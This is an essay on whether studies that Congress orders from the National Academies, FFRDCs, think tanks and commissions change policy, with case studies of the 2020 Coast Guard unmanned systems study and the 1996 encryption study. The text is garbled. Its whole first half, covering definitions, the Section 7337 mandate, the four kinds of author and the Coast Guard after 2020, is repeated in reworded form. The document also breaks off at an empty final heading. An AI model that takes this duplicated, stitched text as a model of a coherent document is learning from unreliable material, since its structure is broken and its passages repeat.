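# Do congressionally mandated outside studies on technology change policy?

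## What a mandated study is and how to tell whether it mattered

A congressionally mandated study is research or advice that the US Congress orders from a body outside the agency concerned. The order is usually in a statute, often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year, but it is sometimes in the committee report that accompanies a bill. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution with a congressional charter, may do the study. So may an independent think tank or a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is a privately run institute with a long-term contract to serve a government sponsor. Congress may also create a temporary commission to do it. Since the 1990s, Congress has sought such advice on encryption, fuel economy, lie detectors, the size of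 the Navy, GPS interference and artificial intelligence.

These studies are a small part of what Congress asks for. According to William Egar's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), an overview for the Congressional Research Service (CRS, the research arm of Congress), federal bodies must submit thousands of reports, notices and studies each year. Most are notifications of a decision, descriptions of what an agency did, or plans. Egar puts studies in a separate group because they look ahead to problems that nobody yet understands well and often include recommendations.

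Critics have long complained that nobody acts on the recommendations of mandated studies. That is hard to check, because a change that a study recommended may happen for other reasons, and a study can matter even if nobody follows its advice.

### From the bill to the finished report

Section 7337 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, is a fairly ordinary mandate, but it is worth following because Congress had ordered nearly the same study once before. The text, reproduced in the National Academies' extracts from the act, concerns the Coast Guard and uncrewed systems (drones, robot boats and underwater vehicles). It calls for an assessment of the "maritime domain awareness" technologies available to the service, which roughly means tools for knowing what is happening at sea. The Academy must describe what such systems can and cannot do in work such as search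 and rescue or vessel monitoring, compare their cost and reliability, and analyze whether they would let the Coast Guard do its job with less money and fewer people. It must also identify the changes in authorities and procedures that the service would need. Unusually, the mandate requires the Academy to evaluate how far these systems have moved from research into effective operations since its own 2020 study of the subject.

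The organization that will do a study often helps write the language ordering it. The National Academies' *Office of Congressional and Government Affairs (OCGA)* negotiates legislative requests with Capitol Hill, and Academy staff will review whether a proposed study is feasible. A version of Section 7337 had already appeared in July 2025, as section 339 of a House Coast Guard bill in the Congressional Record (2025). It was in a subtitle of ten sections on autonomous systems, four of which ordered a report or study. Many proposed studies are dropped before enactment. Negotiators on the same NDAA dropped two other Academy studies, one on the Pentagon's industrial security program and one on health conditions at nuclear missile sites.

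The language requesting a study varies in force. "Shall" in a statute binds the agency. Committee language outside the statute can still be direct. Conferees on a spending bill, for example, told CRS to commission a review of the science advice available to Congress, which became the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment for the US Congress*. By contrast, appropriators writing about the industrial chemicals known as PFAS only "encouraged" the Secretary of Defense to commission a study, in a passage the National Academies also reproduce.

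Even a "shall" can impose a weak duty. Section 7337 requires the Commandant, the head of the Coast Guard, to "seek to enter into an arrangement" with the Academy within 60 days, which is a duty to try. The section provides no money, and the one-year deadline for the report starts only when the arrangement exists, so a slow negotiation delays the report without anyone breaking the law. If the Coast Guard signed on the last of the 60 days, the report is due in February 2027.

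The agency being studied normally pays for the study. The Coast Guard, for example, sponsored the 2020 study that examined it, according to the National Academies' *More Strategic Approach Needed for Coast Guard to Exploit Advancements*.

Academy staff and the sponsor then turn the mandate into a "statement of task", the agreed text that sets which questions the study will answer. According to a 2016 National Academies page, staff and board members work out this text with the sponsor, along with the study's length and cost, before anyone picks the study committee. A committee of the Academies' governing board must approve the result. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, reviewers check that a report covers the statement of task "without exceeding it".

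The two texts can differ quite a lot. In 2018 Congress asked for an assessment of available unmanned technologies, in a sentence almost identical to the one in Section 7337. The statement of task for that study, on the National Academies project page, instead asked the committee to "make recommendations on key considerations" to guide the Coast Guard's priorities for developing, testing and deploying them. An assessment of technologies had become advice on priorities. The committee's answer, the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), fits the second wording better than the first. Its authors did list useful capabilities mission by mission. But their five recommendations are all about management:

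1. Issue a high-level strategy for unmanned systems.
2. Appoint a senior official to champion it.
3. Set up a program office.
4. Make experiments with low-cost systems routine.
5. Work out how much money all this needs.

Next the Academies choose the authors. For the Coast Guard study they appointed ten people with backgrounds in automation, naval engineering, cybersecurity, Coast Guard operations and law. Appointments are provisional at first, and the public has 20 days to comment on them, according to the Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page. By the Academies' own account in the front of the report, the committee met six times between September 2019 and June 2020, and four of the meetings included briefings from industry, academic and government experts.

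Independent experts, anonymous to the committee, then review the draft. The sponsor cannot have the report until that review ends, and all drafts stay confidential afterwards. The report is usually published within a few weeks of a briefing on the same subject. The National Academies briefed Congress on the Coast Guard report on November 10, 2020, nearly two years after the law that ordered it.

After a mandated study is submitted, the law usually doesn't require anyone to do anything further. Section 7337, for example, requires the Academy to submit its assessment to one House committee and one Senate committee, but it doesn't require the Coast Guard to reply or the committees to hold a hearing.

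Congress can require an agency to respond to a study's advice, and the same NDAA has an example. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex must state in its stockpile plan whether its annual spending on maintenance and repair meets a level that the Academies' research council recommended, four percent of the cost of replacing the plant. If spending falls short, the agency must explain why and provide a plan. This response requirement lets the agency disagree with the advice, but only in writing.

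### Four kinds of author

| Body | Who picks the authors | Who pays | Who sees drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | The Academies, with public notice and comment | Usually the agency concerned | Committee, staff and reviewers; the sponsor waits until review ends |
| FFRDC | The institute's managers | The sponsoring agency, under a long-term contract | Depends on the contract; sponsors commonly read drafts |
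| Think tank | The institute's managers | The agency, through a contract for the job | Depends on the contract |
| Congressional commission | Leaders of Congress, sometimes with the President or department heads | Congress, by various routes | Commissioners and their staff |

The Academies work under the tightest public rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use advice from an Academy committee that the government managed or controlled. Members must disclose conflicts of interest to the Academy, which must try to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict and must announce any conflict it decides is unavoidable. The committee must be "fairly balanced", as judged by the Academy. Sessions for gathering evidence are open to the public, the final report is public unless it contains protected material, and the Academy must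 name the principal reviewers afterwards. Congress added these rules in December 1997, so some of the studies people cite as models of Academy independence predate them.

An FFRDC gives up some of that distance in return for access. Federal contracting rules let it see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not, and bar it from competing with private firms for other federal work. The RAND Corporation runs several such centers for the Pentagon. An FFRDC's analysts know the agency well and can work with classified material, but they also depend on that agency for next year's budget. A think tank has no such standing tie and so has less access, although it may well have clients and donors with views of their own. The Academy statute covers neither FFRDCs nor think tanks. We need actual cases to tell how much these differences affect findings.

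Commissions differ from other mandated studies because politicians choose the members. The Congressional Research Service's (CRS) *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a commission as a temporary advisory or commemorative body that Congress establishes, that reports to Congress, and that has some or all of its members appointed by members of Congress. It counts more than 170 since 1989. An earlier CRS report, *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022), found 168 up to the end of 2020 by searching enacted laws one by one. Most commissions study a policy problem, while a minority plan anniversaries and memorials. They cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million. Their deadlines range from under six months to three years or more, and finding commissioners, staff and an office can take the first six months.

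### Why Congress asks

The respectable reason for Congress to mandate a study is that legislators and their staff can't be experts in drone endurance or cryptography, while a panel can spend a year on one subject. CRS lists expertise first among the uses of commissions, and it plainly applies to the other bodies as well.

A second motive is to reach agreement. Legislators may find a proposal easier to accept from a bipartisan panel than from the other party, and the panel can bargain in private. In the extreme case, Congress binds itself in advance. Five times it has let a commission draw up a list of military bases to close and then considered the list under special fast-track procedures, so that no member had to vote against a base at home. This arrangement gets results because Congress built the decision into the mandate, and hardly any technology study has a similar provision.

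Legislators can also fall back on mandating a study when they disagree about substance. Egar describes a similar compromise behind reporting requirements in general, where some members want to give the executive a new power, others don't, and they agree to grant it with a duty to report. Ordering a study instead of making a decision takes this compromise a step further and delays the decision. A study already under way can serve the same purpose. When the NDAA negotiators dropped the Academy review of industrial security, they pointed to a review that the Pentagon had begun on its own and said they looked forward to discussing its results.

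Critics cited in the CRS overview say commissions help legislators avoid blame. A legislator who votes for one, they argue, gets credit for addressing a controversy without taking a side. The legislator can then share the credit if the findings prove popular, or let the commission take the blame if they don't.

It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether Congress ordered a study to build consensus or to avoid blame, because the two look the same on paper. The wording of the mandate helps a little. Section 7337 reads like oversight meant to find out whether the Coast Guard is keeping up, and members of Congress are unlikely to lose their seats over Coast Guard drones. It is more reasonable to suspect blame avoidance in studies of encryption or polygraphs, where powerful agencies and angry constituencies were on opposite sides.

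### Adoption, influence and three kinds of use

A recommendation is adopted when a law, rule, budget or organizational change matches it, as when a committee recommends a new office and the agency opens one three years later. The study's influence is the part of that change that would not have happened, or not at that time, without the study. Adoption is a matter of record, but evidence of influence is always indirect because no one can observe what would have happened without the study. That evidence includes the timing of the change, how closely its details match the recommendation, who cited the study while the decision was still open, and what similar agencies did without one. Study bodies tend to list adoptions when they describe their impact, but such lists are only a starting point for judging influence.

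Political scientists who study the use of research usually distinguish three kinds. In instrumental use, the kind most people have in mind, an official reads a finding and acts on it. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how people understand a problem. In symbolic use, someone who has already taken a position cites the study to support it, or cites the fact that a study is under way as a reason not to act yet.

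Much of this thinking goes back to the Harvard scholar Carol Weiss, who had been writing on the subject since the 1970s. *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, began with her profession's disappointment that programs changed little after evaluators reported on them. She thought evaluators wrongly imagined one decision maker in firm control, when policy comes out of bargaining among many people with different interests. No study covers everything these people have to worry about, such as cost or who will object. Often, without any moment of decision, small steps in different offices close off options until a course of action exists that nobody consciously chose. Officials frequently can't say in advance what information they would need, and the people who run a program tend to like it as it is.

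A single study rarely redirects the program it examined. Weiss still saw reason for optimism because decision makers told researchers that ideas from evaluations influenced them. In this process, which she called "enlightenment", findings reach policymakers through their staff, the press, interest groups and expert panels, until people take them for granted without remembering the source. She was also fairly relaxed about people using findings as ammunition, because a one-sided use of evidence can still decide a matter when the sides are evenly balanced or important players are undecided.

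Weiss was mostly discussing evaluations of existing social programs. A study of a new technology might have an advantage, because there may be no established program to defend. She also observed that officials listen more readily early in a policy debate than late in it, which ought to favor studies of new technologies.

But enlightenment can be used to explain away any failure, because whenever officials ignore a report, its defenders can say that it changed the conversation. That claim is credible only if they can point to something from the study, such as a number or a distinction, that opponents later had to argue with.

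### The Coast Guard after 2020

To distinguish adoption from influence, we need to know who ordered the study and why, what questions it was meant to answer, what changed, and what else could explain the change. The 2020 Coast Guard study is a good test case because the service accepted the advice. The trade magazine Seapower reported that the committee called for a faster and more strategic approach and that the Coast Guard agreed.

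In September 2023 Sean Pribyl, a maritime lawyer who had sat on the committee, reviewed the Coast Guard's response to each recommendation before a U.S. House subcommittee. The Coast Guard had issued an Unmanned Systems Strategic Plan that March, which appeared to meet the first recommendation. It had not appointed an admiral or senior executive as champion, but it had made a captain its unmanned systems lead, and Pribyl said this met the intent. It had no program office, only a policy council drawn from several offices. It had conducted some experiments, including joint exercises with the Navy's robot ships. Pribyl reported no action on the funding study. His assessment is generous in places, such as accepting a captain in place of an admiral, and he was judging the response to his own committee's work.

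Two years later the record looked better. On December 16, 2025, two days before Section 7337 became law, the committee's chair, Heidi Perry, testified before the same subcommittee. She welcomed the 2023 plan and a new Robotics and Autonomous Systems office as "essential steps", but said she could not identify everything the service had done (Perry, 2025, *Testimony of Heidi C. Perry*). Neither she nor Pribyl claimed that the study had caused any of the service's actions.

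The Coast Guard's own account of the new office does not mention the Academies. In the excerpts in Marine Link's *US Subcommittee Mulls Technology* (2025), Rear Admiral David Barata told the same hearing that the service had set up the office on July 1, 2025 as part of Force Design 2028, a reorganization of the whole service. The office also matches the recommendation less closely than it first appears to. The 2020 committee wanted an office that would coordinate, and argued against one that "authorizes and directs", but the Coast Guard merged several offices into one responsible for buying and fielding autonomous systems. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, also provided $266 million for long-range drones and $75 million for autonomous maritime systems. This was more or less what the committee had hoped for when it asked Congress for bigger budgets, but it was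 procurement money in a huge law that had many other causes.

The strongest rival explanation, that the Coast Guard would have made these changes anyway, comes from the 2020 report itself. The report supported its advice with precedents: the Navy had created a senior post for unmanned systems in 2015, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had just published a strategy and planned an office. It also predicted that the Coast Guard would be "impelled" to follow as it worked alongside services that used such systems. If that prediction is right, the study can at most have sped up the changes or shaped their details. I would look for that effect in the 2023 strategy, although a strategy was also the cheapest of the five recommendations to carry out. Barata said the new office would speed up the 2023 plan, so if the study influenced the plan, it may have had a small influence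 on the office too.

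## What a mandated study is and how to tell whether it mattered

A congressionally mandated study is research or advice that the US Congress orders from a body outside the agency concerned. The order is usually in a statute, often the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress passes every year, but sometimes it is in the committee report that accompanies a bill. The outside body may be a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which is a private institution with a congressional charter. It may also be an independent think tank, a temporary commission created by Congress, or a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is a privately run institute with a long-term contract to serve a government sponsor. Since the 1990s, Congress has sought such advice on encryption, fuel economy, lie detectors, the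 size of the Navy, interference with GPS, and artificial intelligence.

These studies make up a small part of what Congress asks for. Federal bodies must submit thousands of reports, notices and studies each year, according to William Egar's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), an overview for the Congressional Research Service (CRS, the research arm of Congress). Most are notifications of a decision, descriptions of what an agency did, or plans. Egar puts studies in a separate group because they often include recommendations and look ahead to problems that nobody yet understands well.

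Critics complain that decision makers mostly ignore the studies' recommendations. This is hard to check because policy can change as a study recommended for unrelated reasons, and a study can matter even if no one follows its recommendations.

### From the bill to the finished report

Section 7337 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, is a fairly ordinary mandate, but it is worth following because Congress had ordered nearly the same study once before. The text, reproduced in the National Academies' extracts from the act, concerns the Coast Guard and uncrewed systems such as drones, robot boats and underwater vehicles. It requires the Academy to assess the "maritime domain awareness" technologies available to the service, which are roughly tools for knowing what is happening at sea. The Academy must describe what such systems can and cannot do in work such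 as search and rescue or vessel monitoring, compare their cost and reliability, and analyze whether they would let the Coast Guard do its job with less money and fewer people. It must also identify the changes in authorities and procedures that the service would need. Unusually, the Academy must evaluate how far these systems have moved from research into effective operations since its own 2020 study of the subject.

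The organization that will conduct a study often helps word the request for it. The National Academies' *Office of Congressional and Government Affairs (OCGA)* negotiates legislative requests with Capitol Hill, and Academy staff will review whether a proposed activity is feasible. A version of Section 7337 had already appeared in July 2025, as section 339 of a House Coast Guard bill in the Congressional Record (2025). It was in a subtitle of ten sections on autonomous systems, four of which ordered a report or study. Negotiators sometimes drop proposed studies, as they did in the same NDAA with two other Academy studies, one on the Pentagon's industrial security program and one on health conditions at nuclear missile sites.

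The language Congress uses to request studies varies in force. "Shall" in a statute binds the agency. Committee language outside the statute can still be quite direct. For example, conferees on a spending bill told the Congressional Research Service to commission a review of the science advice available to Congress. That review became the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment for the US Congress*. Legislators writing about the industrial chemicals known as PFAS only encouraged the Secretary of Defense to commission a study, in a passage the National Academies reproduce.

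A study mandate that uses the word "shall" can still be weak. Section 7337 requires the Commandant, the head of the Coast Guard, to "seek to enter into an arrangement" with the Academy within 60 days, which is only a duty to try. The section provides no money, and the one-year deadline for the report starts only when the arrangement is made, so a slow negotiation can delay the report without anyone breaking the law. If the Coast Guard signed on the 60th day, the report is due in February 2027.

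The agency being studied normally pays for the study. The Coast Guard, for example, sponsored the 2020 study of itself, according to the National Academies' *More Strategic Approach Needed for Coast Guard to Exploit Advancements*.

Academy staff and the sponsor then turn the mandate into a "statement of task", the agreed text that sets which questions the study will answer. According to a 2016 National Academies page, staff and board members work out this text with the sponsor, along with the study's length and cost, before anyone picks a committee. The executive committee of a governing board must approve the result. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, reviewers check that a report covers the statement of task "without exceeding it".

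The mandate and the statement of task can differ quite a lot. In 2018 Congress asked for an assessment of available unmanned technologies, in a sentence almost identical to the one in Section 7337. The statement of task for that study, on the National Academies project page, instead asked the committee for recommendations on "key considerations" to guide the Coast Guard's priorities in developing, testing and deploying them. An assessment of technologies had become advice on priorities. The committee's answer, the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), fits the second wording better than the first. The authors did list useful capabilities mission by mission. But their five recommendations are all about management:

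1. Issue a high-level strategy for unmanned systems.
2. Appoint a senior official to champion it.
3. Set up a program office.
4. Make experiments with low-cost systems routine.
5. Work out how much money all this needs.

The Academies choose the authors. For the Coast Guard study they appointed ten people with backgrounds in automation, naval engineering, cybersecurity, Coast Guard operations and law. Such appointments are provisional at first, and the public has 20 days to comment on them, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page. The National Academies state in the front of the report that the committee met six times between September 2019 and June 2020, and that four of the meetings included briefings from industry, academic and government experts.

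Independent experts then review the draft without the committee knowing who they are. The sponsor receives the report only after that review ends, and drafts stay confidential. The report is delivered as a publication, usually with a briefing. The National Academies briefed Congress on the Coast Guard report on November 10, 2020, nearly two years after the 2018 law.

In most cases, no one is required to act on a mandated study once Congress receives it. Section 7337, for example, requires the Academy to submit its assessment to one House committee and one Senate committee, but it doesn't require the Coast Guard to reply or the committees to hold a hearing.

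Congress can attach such a duty, as it did elsewhere in the same NDAA. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex must state in its stockpile plan whether its annual spending on maintenance and repair meets the level that the Academies' research council recommended, which is four percent of what the plant would cost to replace. If spending falls short, the agency must give its reasons and a plan. This response requirement lets the agency disagree with the advice, but it must do so in writing.

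### Four kinds of author

| Body | Who picks the authors | Who pays | Who sees drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | The Academies, with public notice and comment | Usually the agency concerned | Committee, staff and reviewers; the sponsor waits until review ends |
| FFRDC | The institute's managers | The sponsoring agency, under a long-term contract | Depends on the contract; sponsors commonly read drafts |
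| Think tank | The institute's managers | The agency, through a contract for the job | Depends on the contract |
| Congressional commission | Leaders of Congress, sometimes with the President or department heads | Congress, by various routes | Commissioners and their staff |

The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* bars agencies from using advice from an Academy committee that the government managed or controlled. Members must disclose conflicts of interest to the Academy, which must try to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict and must announce any conflict it decides is unavoidable. The committee must be "fairly balanced", as judged by the Academy. Sessions for gathering evidence are normally open, the final report is public unless it contains protected material, and the Academy must name the principal reviewers afterwards. Congress added these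 rules in December 1997, so they did not apply to the 1996 encryption study.

An FFRDC has less of that distance but more access. Federal contracting rules let it see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not, and they bar it from competing with private firms for other federal work. The RAND Corporation runs several such centers for the Pentagon. An FFRDC's analysts know the agency well and can work with classified material, but they depend on the same sponsor for next year's budget. A think tank has no such standing tie and so has less access, although it may well have clients and donors with views of their own. The Academy statute covers neither FFRDCs nor think tanks.

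Commissions are different because politicians choose the members. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one by five features: Congress establishes it, it is temporary, its role is advisory or commemorative, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. Congress has established more than 170 since 1989. The Congressional Research Service's earlier *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022) searched enacted laws and found 168 up to the end of 2020. The vast majority study a policy problem, and the rest plan anniversaries and memorials. Commissions cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, and their deadlines range from under six months to three years or more. Finding commissioners, staff and an office can take the first six months.

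### Why Congress asks

The respectable reason for mandating a study is to get expertise that Congress lacks. Legislators and their staff can't all be experts in drone endurance or cryptography, but a panel can spend a year on one subject. CRS lists this first among the uses of commissions, and it clearly applies to the other bodies that conduct mandated studies.

Congress also mandates studies to help its members agree. Legislators may find a proposal easier to accept from a bipartisan panel than from the other party, and the panel can bargain in private. In the extreme case, Congress limits its own choices in advance. Five times it has let a commission draw up a list of military bases to close and then considered the list under fast-track procedures, which shielded members from the charge that they had failed to save a base at home. This works because Congress built the decision into the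 mandate, which it rarely does for technology studies.

Legislators can also mandate a study because they disagree about substance. Egar describes a similar compromise behind reporting requirements in general, in which some members want to give the executive a new power, others don't, and they agree to grant it with a duty to report. Ordering a study instead of making a decision goes further, because it postpones the decision. A study already under way can serve the same purpose. When the NDAA negotiators dropped the Academy review of industrial security, they pointed to a review that the Pentagon had begun on its own and said they looked forward to its final report.

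The least flattering account is that legislators want to avoid blame. According to critics in the CRS overview, a legislator who votes for a commission gets credit for addressing a controversy without taking a side. If the findings are popular, the legislator can share the credit, and if not, the commission takes the blame.

It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether Congress ordered a study to build consensus or to avoid blame, because the two look the same on paper. The wording of the mandate helps a little. Section 7337 reads like oversight meant to find out whether the Coast Guard is keeping up, and members of Congress seem unlikely to lose their seats over Coast Guard drones. Suspicion of blame avoidance is more reasonable where powerful agencies or industries have a lot to lose.

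### Adoption, influence and three kinds of use

Adoption is a change in law, rules, budget or organization that matches a study's recommendation, such as an agency opening a new office three years after a committee recommended one. Influence is the part of that change that would not have happened, or would not have happened then, without the study. Adoption can be confirmed from records, but the evidence for influence is always indirect because no one can observe what would have happened without the study. That evidence consists of the timing, how closely the details match, who cited the study while the decision was still open, and what similar agencies did without one.

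Scholars usually distinguish three kinds of research use. In instrumental use, the kind most people have in mind, an official reads a finding and acts on it. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how people understand a problem. In symbolic use, someone cites a study to support a position they have already taken, or cites a study still under way as a reason to delay action.

Much of this thinking goes back to the Harvard scholar Carol Weiss, who had been writing on the subject since the 1970s. *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, began with evaluators' disappointment that programs went on much as before after they reported on them. She thought policy comes out of bargaining among many people with different interests, not from the single decision maker, firmly in control, whom evaluators imagined. No study covers all of these people's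 concerns, such as cost or who will object. Often there is no moment of decision, because small steps in different offices close off options until a course of action exists that nobody consciously chose. Officials frequently can't say in advance what information they would need, and the people who run a program tend to like it as it is.

So a single study rarely redirects the program it examined. Weiss still found reason for optimism, because decision makers told researchers that ideas from evaluation did influence them. In this process, called "enlightenment", findings reach policymakers through their staff, the press, interest groups and expert panels until people take them for granted. She was also fairly unconcerned about one side using studies as political ammunition, since such evidence can still matter a lot when power is evenly spread or when important players have not yet taken a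 stand.

Weiss was discussing mostly evaluations of existing programs. A study of a new technology might have an advantage because there may be no established program to defend. She also observed that officials listen more readily early in a policy debate than late in it, which should favor studies of new technologies.

The weakness of enlightenment as an explanation, though, is that whenever officials ignore a report, its defenders can say that it changed the conversation. That claim deserves belief only when they can point to something specific, such as a number or distinction from the study that opponents later had to argue with.

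### The Coast Guard after 2020

Distinguishing adoption from influence requires knowing who ordered the study and why, what question it had to answer, what changed, and what else could explain the change. The 2020 Coast Guard study is a good first case because the service welcomed the advice. The magazine Seapower reported that the committee called for a faster and more strategic approach and that the Coast Guard agreed.

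In September 2023 Sean Pribyl, a maritime lawyer who had sat on the committee, reviewed the Coast Guard's response to each recommendation before a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives. The Coast Guard had issued an Unmanned Systems Strategic Plan that March, which appeared to meet the first recommendation. It had not appointed an admiral or senior executive as champion, but it had made a captain its unmanned systems lead, and Pribyl said this met the intent. It had no program office, only a policy committee of people from several offices. It had done some experiments, including joint exercises with the Navy's robot ships. Pribyl reported no action on the funding study. He was grading the response to his own committee's work, and his scoring is generous in places, such as accepting a captain in place of an admiral or senior executive.

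The record looked better two years later, when the committee's chair testified before the same subcommittee on December 16, 2025, two days before Section 7337 became law. In *Testimony of Heidi C. Perry*, Perry (2025) welcomed the 2023 plan and a new Robotics and Autonomous Systems office as "essential steps" but noted that she could not identify everything the service had done. Neither she nor Pribyl claimed that the study had caused any of these actions.

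The Coast Guard explained the new office differently. According to Marine Link's *US Subcommittee Mulls Technology* (2025), Rear Admiral David Barata told the same hearing that the service had set it up on July 1, 2025 as part of Force Design 2028, its reorganization plan. The office also matches the recommendation less closely than it first appears to. The 2020 committee preferred an office that would coordinate to one that "authorizes and directs", but the Coast Guard merged several offices into one responsible for acquiring autonomous systems and bringing them into service. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, also provided $266 million for long-range drones and $75 million for autonomous maritime systems. The committee had asked Congress for bigger budgets, but mainly for research, and a law of that size had many other causes.

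The strongest rival explanation, that the Coast Guard was heading toward these changes anyway, comes from the 2020 report itself. To support its advice, the report cited the Navy, which had created a senior post for unmanned systems in 2015, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had just published a strategy and planned an office. It also predicted that the Coast Guard would be "impelled" to follow as it worked alongside services that used such systems. If so, the study can at most have sped up the changes or shaped their details. The 2023 strategy is the most likely place to find such an effect, though a strategy document was also among the cheapest of the five recommendations to carry out. Barata said that the new office would speed up the 2023 plan, so if the study influenced the plan, it may have had a little influence on the office too.

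The only clearly documented consequence of the 2020 study is Section 7337, in which Congress cites the study by title. Congress is also asking about cost again. The new mandate calls for acquisition, maintenance and lifecycle costs, although Perry had told the subcommittee that a business case for each system might be impractical because crews and equipment serve many missions at once. The Academy must also evaluate how far uncrewed systems have moved into operations since the 2020 study was published, but Congress has not asked whether the study contributed to that change.

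## The 1996 encryption study

The Coast Guard agreed with the advice it received, so it is hard to tell what effect the advice had. The encryption study is a better test because it contradicted the government. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council (NRC), which then ran the Academies' studies, told the Clinton administration that its encryption policy was not working. The administration rejected the central recommendation in writing, but by January 2000 it had dropped most of what the committee had objected to. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the committee, because the administration was also under pressure from software companies, a majority of the House and foreign competitors.

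### What people were fighting about

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits is the usual rough measure of strength. An attacker can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one. By 1996 someone had broken a 40-bit key with a single workstation in about a week. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a government-approved method from the 1970s on which much of the banking system relied, used 56-bit keys.

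Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition and generally required a separate license for each export sale. Software with 40-bit keys was exempt. Most companies did not want to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export rule also limited the encryption Americans could buy. The administration used the rule for that purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a January 2001 history of the dispute.

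The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that they would no longer be able to read what they intercepted. They favored key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key and gives it to the police when the law allows. In April 1993 the administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for government telephones, with two federal agencies each holding half of every key. Officials hoped that industry would adopt it too. Industry rejected government-held keys, so officials proposed private escrow agents instead, and in 1996 they renamed the idea "key recovery". They also offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they built key recovery into their products.

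### The mandate and the committee

Congress ordered the study in November 1993, seven months after the Clipper announcement, in section 267 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1994. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reprints the section at the front. The act gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to request a "comprehensive study" of how encryption affected national security, law enforcement, American industry and privacy. A separate item asked how export controls affected industry's commercial interests. Congress did not ask how the controls helped intelligence gathering, but the study committee discussed it.

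Congress did not ask for recommendations either, but the committee put "making recommendations" on its own list of tasks. Its chair, Kenneth Dam, read section 267 generously when he wrote that it commanded the committee to propose a workable policy. This later happened with the Coast Guard too, when an order to assess something led to advice on what to do.

The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the study. Defense, the NSA's parent department, did not sign its contract until September 30, 1994, about ten months after the law was enacted. Once its last member received a security clearance, the committee worked fairly fast, and the NRC released the report 13 months later, on May 30, 1996.

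Dam was a law professor at the University of Chicago and had been deputy secretary of state under Reagan. His 15 colleagues included a former attorney general, a former deputy director of the NSA, a retired general, Martin Hellman, who co-invented public-key cryptography, and Raymond Ozzie, who developed Lotus Notes. Dam wrote that members had wondered at first whether they could talk to each other. They met for 23 days in all and reached unanimous agreement, which Dam credited partly to the closed process. In his prepared Senate testimony, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1997), he said that consensus would have been "impossible to reach" under the federal law on open advisory committees.

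### "If you knew what we knew"

Defenders of the controls said that the reasons for the policy were secret and that "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us," an argument outsiders could not answer. Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had made a similar argument in 1982, writing that the details of why information needed protection were often more sensitive than the information itself.

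Without denying that some secrets were legitimate, the committee pointed out that people who suspect the government of hiding bad policy behind secrecy are the least likely to take its word, so the argument is "essentially a plea for trust". Its solution was to have people whom both sides might believe review the classified material. Thirteen of the 16 members obtained clearances, and the statute required the NSA to cooperate fully with them. Those 13 concluded unanimously that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without the classified facts.

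Their reason was that general policy did not depend on the classified details. In classified briefings, they learned, for example, which friendly and unfriendly countries were engaged in which intelligence activities. An official deciding what to do about one country tomorrow needs its name, but someone deciding on a general policy needs to know only that there will always be friendly and unfriendly countries.

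This reply is strong, but the committee admitted that it could not tell whether an agency had withheld something. It answered that several members knew the agencies' work from the inside and heard nothing inconsistent with their experience, and that the agencies had every incentive to make their best case. The agencies had also assured the committee that it had heard everything relevant, so they could not plausibly claim afterwards that one more secret would have changed its mind. A skeptic might add that a committee chosen for balance could weigh the same secrets differently from the officials responsible for using them.

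### What the committee recommended

The committee's easiest recommendation was against any ban on encryption within the United States, since the administration said it did not want a ban either. The committee thought a ban on unescrowed encryption would be largely unenforceable, because users could get the software from foreign websites or scramble a message themselves before feeding it to an approved device. A ban would also raise free-speech problems.

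The National Research Council committee's controversial recommendation was to relax export controls progressively without abolishing them. Products with 56-bit DES should be as easy to export as 40-bit products were, and officials should raise the threshold periodically as technology improved. Companies on an approved list could get stronger products if they agreed to provide readable text in response to a lawful request. Exporters would have to give the government their technical specifications, with source code if necessary, and design their 56-bit products so that users could not strengthen the encryption by applying DES three times. The committee accepted that intelligence agencies would lose access to some information, but it expected them to lose more if foreign customers turned to foreign suppliers with stronger products.

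The study advised the government to experiment with key escrow for its own purposes and to stop promoting it aggressively. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, the criminals with the most to hide could easily get around it, and nobody knew whether customers wanted it. Businesses might well want spare keys to their stored files, but they had little use for spare keys to their phone calls and messages, which were what the police wanted to intercept.

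The committee also called DES "good enough" for most purposes and mistakenly predicted that it would probably remain so for a decade, because only the best-funded attackers could repeatedly break it by trial and error.

### From rejection to retreat

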